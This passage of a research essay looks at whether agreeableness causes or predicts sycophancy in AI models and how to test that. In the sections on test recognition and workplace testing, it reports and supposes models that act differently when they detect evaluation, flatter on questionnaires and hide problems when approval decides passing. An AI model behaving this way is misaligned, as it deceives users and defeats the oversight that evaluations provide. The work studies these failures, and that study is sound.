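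The comparison with no persona is the most useful result for designing a better test. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.36 as an ordinary assistant and averaged 0.05 across the personas, and over 99 per cent of the personas scored below the ordinary assistant. Even most of the accommodating mediators were therefore less sycophantic than the default character. Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona gives a model something to hold on to. Whatever the reason, a researcher who compared one disagreeable persona with the default would wrongly attribute the drop in sycophancy to low agreeableness, when nearly any persona would have produced it.

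### Testing cause

A causal test changes one model's agreeableness and measures the effect on its sycophancy. A researcher can change agreeableness by prompting, training or steering the model. Each method also changes other things, so each needs its own controls, which should match the intervention in everything except agreeableness.

| Method | How the trait is lowered | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
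| Prompt | A description of a less kind and cooperative person, with no mention of honesty or disagreement | An equally long description of an unrelated trait; a request for a blunter tone; a plain instruction not to endorse mistakes |
| Training | Conversations rewritten to make the assistant less kind and cooperative, with the facts unchanged | The original conversations; the same conversations in a blunter tone; the originals with added examples of correcting users |
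| Steering | Subtracting a direction for agreeableness from the internal activity | A random direction of the same size; a direction for a blunter tone; a direction for endorsing mistakes |

These controls are needed because, in earlier experiments, training on unaltered chats lowered small models' accuracy about as much as training on warm ones, and training on personality statements with shuffled answers could still make a model refuse harmful requests.

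Researchers have to check separately in each model that the control prompts have as strong an effect as the agreeableness prompt. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much they affected different models, and the rankings were nearly unrelated between model families. For example, the correlation between Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B was 0.12. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini were the exception, at 0.44. A control prompt that is as strong as the agreeableness prompt in one model may therefore be weak in another.

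A prompt may also change what the model assumes about the situation. Lin describes a study in which raising a product's price from $5 to $8 could lead a model to assume that competitors' prices had risen too. Similarly, a model told that it is kind might infer that it is talking to someone in distress, whom people rarely contradict. Every version of the prompt should therefore specify the same job, kind of user and task.

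The plain instruction is the hardest control for a personality change to beat. In Keough's study, telling the models to put truth above agreement lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16, where 1 is the best possible score. (A longer procedure that made the model check the facts step by step did slightly worse, at 1.42.) A personality change can hardly improve on 1.16, so a developer who only wants to reduce sycophancy should probably start with the instruction.

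A less agreeable assistant should share less money in a game and forgive a defecting partner less readily, but an assistant told to correct mistakes has no reason to do either. The researcher should list such behaviours in advance, along with some that agreeableness should not affect, such as arithmetic and knowledge of chemistry. If only sycophancy falls, the prompt probably worked as an instruction. If arithmetic also gets worse, the change may have damaged the model's general ability.

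She also needs evidence that agreeableness fell. The questionnaire is poor evidence, since a model's answers can change without its behaviour changing. Instead, people could read conversations on unrelated subjects, without knowing which version of the model wrote them, and rate how kind and cooperative the model is.

Sycophancy should also fall gradually with the agreeableness ratings across five levels of the trait. A sudden change at the most extreme setting would look more like play-acting or, with steering, like disrupted text. The three methods should also agree on the direction of the effect. A persona high in conscientiousness and agreeableness barely affected Llama's refusals when researchers prompted it, but made the model comply with most harmful requests when they steered it. If the methods disagreed in this way about sycophancy, "agreeableness" would not be a single cause.

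This test is much easier to make precise than the comparison between models. Detecting a fall in sycophancy from 30 to 25 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 1,250 questions for each version, which is a practical number. The result applies only to the model that was changed, so the researcher should repeat the experiment in several model families. For the training method, she should also train each version several times from different random seeds, because runs of the same recipe can produce different models. If people consistently rate the changed models as less agreeable, but sycophancy falls no more than under the matched controls, the causal claim is wrong as a general statement.

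### Testing usefulness

An evaluator can forecast how sycophantic an assistant will be from its scores on capability tests and a trial of fifty conversations. If adding the agreeableness profile improves that forecast, psychologists call the improvement incremental validity.

The method for scoring capability is well established. *Safetywashing* (2024) combines scores from several capability tests into one total, weighted so that the totals differ as much as possible between models. It then measures how strongly each safety test correlates with that total.

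The following numbers are invented. Suppose a forecast from capability and fifty conversations has a correlation of 0.70 with sycophancy in later public use, and agreeableness has a correlation of 0.40 with it. Whether agreeableness helps depends on a third number, its correlation with the existing forecast. Writing *b* for 0.70, *a* for 0.40 and *c* for that overlap, the share of the variation that the two explain together is

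(*b*² + *a*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²)

| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of agreeableness with the existing forecast (*c*) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Variation explained by the existing forecast | 49% | 49% |
| Variation explained after adding agreeableness | 49.3% | 60% |

With the large overlap, the calculation is (0.49 + 0.16 − 0.28) / 0.75, or 0.493. The score predicts sycophancy reasonably well by itself but adds almost nothing to the prediction from the fifty conversations. With the small overlap, the same score improves that prediction by a useful amount. Readers can't tell the two cases apart if a study reports only the correlation of 0.40.

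Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on safety benchmarks. General knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success on a set of customer-service tasks. After they adjusted for general knowledge, none of three safety benchmarks had a detectable link with success on those tasks. One of the three, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks to carry out. It correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after the same adjustment, but both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. With about twenty models, the study could reliably detect only adjusted correlations of about 0.62 or higher, so its negative results are inconclusive. Even the small-overlap case above, where the improvement is substantial, would need about 35 independent assistants.

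The trial should fit the forecasting formula on some assistants and test it on others, preferably from different developers. Adding any variable, even a random one, nearly always improves a formula's fit to the data used to build it.

The test should also compare the questionnaire with test conversations that take the same number of calls to the model. A questionnaire of sixty statements takes sixty calls, enough for about sixty short conversations. If an assistant's true rate of sycophancy is 30 per cent, fifty conversations estimate it to within about 13 percentage points, and adding sixty more narrows that to about 9. If the extra sixty conversations improve the forecast at least as much as the profile does, the usefulness claim fails for this behaviour.

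A fairer trial would use behaviour that takes a lot of resources to test directly, such as how an assistant responds when a manager is wrong during a week of office work.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that an assistant behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They showed each model 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each was. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the three companies whose models they compared, the newest model scored highest, so later models may well score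 higher still.

The models judge partly by style. Every model, whichever company made it, rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings of real conversations. More importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it.

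Evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

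A personality questionnaire is especially easy to recognize as a test, since few users ask an assistant to rate sixty statements about itself. Contreras cites a study in which models' answers became more flattering as they answered more items. The shift was as large as 1.2 standard deviations and was greater in more capable models. Putting each statement in its own conversation, as Contreras did, should reduce this effect.

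If assistants recognize that they are being tested, the result for agreeableness could even reverse. Suppose agreeable assistants try hardest to please whoever they think is watching. In an obvious sycophancy test, they correct the user because the evaluator wants them to, so they appear less sycophantic than disagreeable assistants, even though they flatter real users more. The test would then show a negative correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy when the true correlation is positive.

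No single precaution solves the problem of models recognizing tests. Researchers can build test conversations from real ones, with the users' permission, and have a separate copy of the model rate how much each one looks like a test. If the link between agreeableness and sycophancy depends strongly on that rating, researchers shouldn't rely on the link. In open models, they can also try to directly change whether the model recognizes a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. The best check is to compare test results with conversations after release, but usually only the company that runs the assistant can do this.

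### From quiz answers to work

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) notes that tests described as behavioural often resemble questionnaires more than realistic conversations with people. Even small changes of format can affect the results. Contreras measured the same tendencies with statements to rate and with short scenarios that offered four responses, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

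Models can also rank differently on tests of judging conduct than on tests of acting. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records as harmless on R-Judge. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which makes weak models look safer.

To test sycophancy at work, an evaluator could give an assistant access to a company's files for a day and ask it to prepare a budget. The manager has written that sales will double next year, but the records show sales falling. The evaluator checks the finished budget and the files, and ignores how politely the assistant writes. In a second version, the manager expresses no opinion, which shows whether the assistant can find the problem. In a third, the manager's approval decides whether the assistant passes the task.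 Comparing the first and third versions shows how much the incentive matters. Running each with more and less agreeable variants of the same model shows how much agreeableness matters.

### What each view predicts

The four views differ on several of these results, though less sharply than their supporters sometimes suggest. The predictions below are for agreeableness and sycophancy. "Trained character" is the view that character matters but questionnaires designed for humans don't measure it.

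| Test | Human traits | Self-description only | Trained character | Goals and circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: scores compared with new tasks across independent models | Positive correlation, probably 0.20 or more | Correlation near zero | Near zero for the questionnaire, positive for measures of behaviour or internal activity | Weak correlation that changes with the task's incentives |
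| Cause: lower agreeableness by prompt, training and steering | Sycophancy falls with all three, in step with the dose, and related behaviour changes too | Self-ratings change, but sycophancy falls no more than under matched controls | Sycophancy falls if the change reaches the underlying character, whatever the questionnaire shows | Sycophancy falls little while pleasing the user still pays |
| Usefulness: add the profile to capability and a small direct sample | Forecasts improve, mostly for situations nobody has tested | No improvement | No improvement from the questionnaire, some from internal measures | Less improvement than from knowing the assistant's goals and incentives |
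| Recognition: use conversations that models don't take for tests | The link with agreeableness remains | Any link found in obvious tests weakens or disappears | Trained honesty carries over to unrecognised tests | Behaviour changes if the assistant expects no check |
| Work: the manager's approval decides whether the assistant passes | More agreeable versions hide more problems with or without the incentive | Questionnaire scores don't show which assistants hide problems | Versions trained to be honest report problems despite the incentive | Most versions hide more problems when approval counts, whatever their personality |
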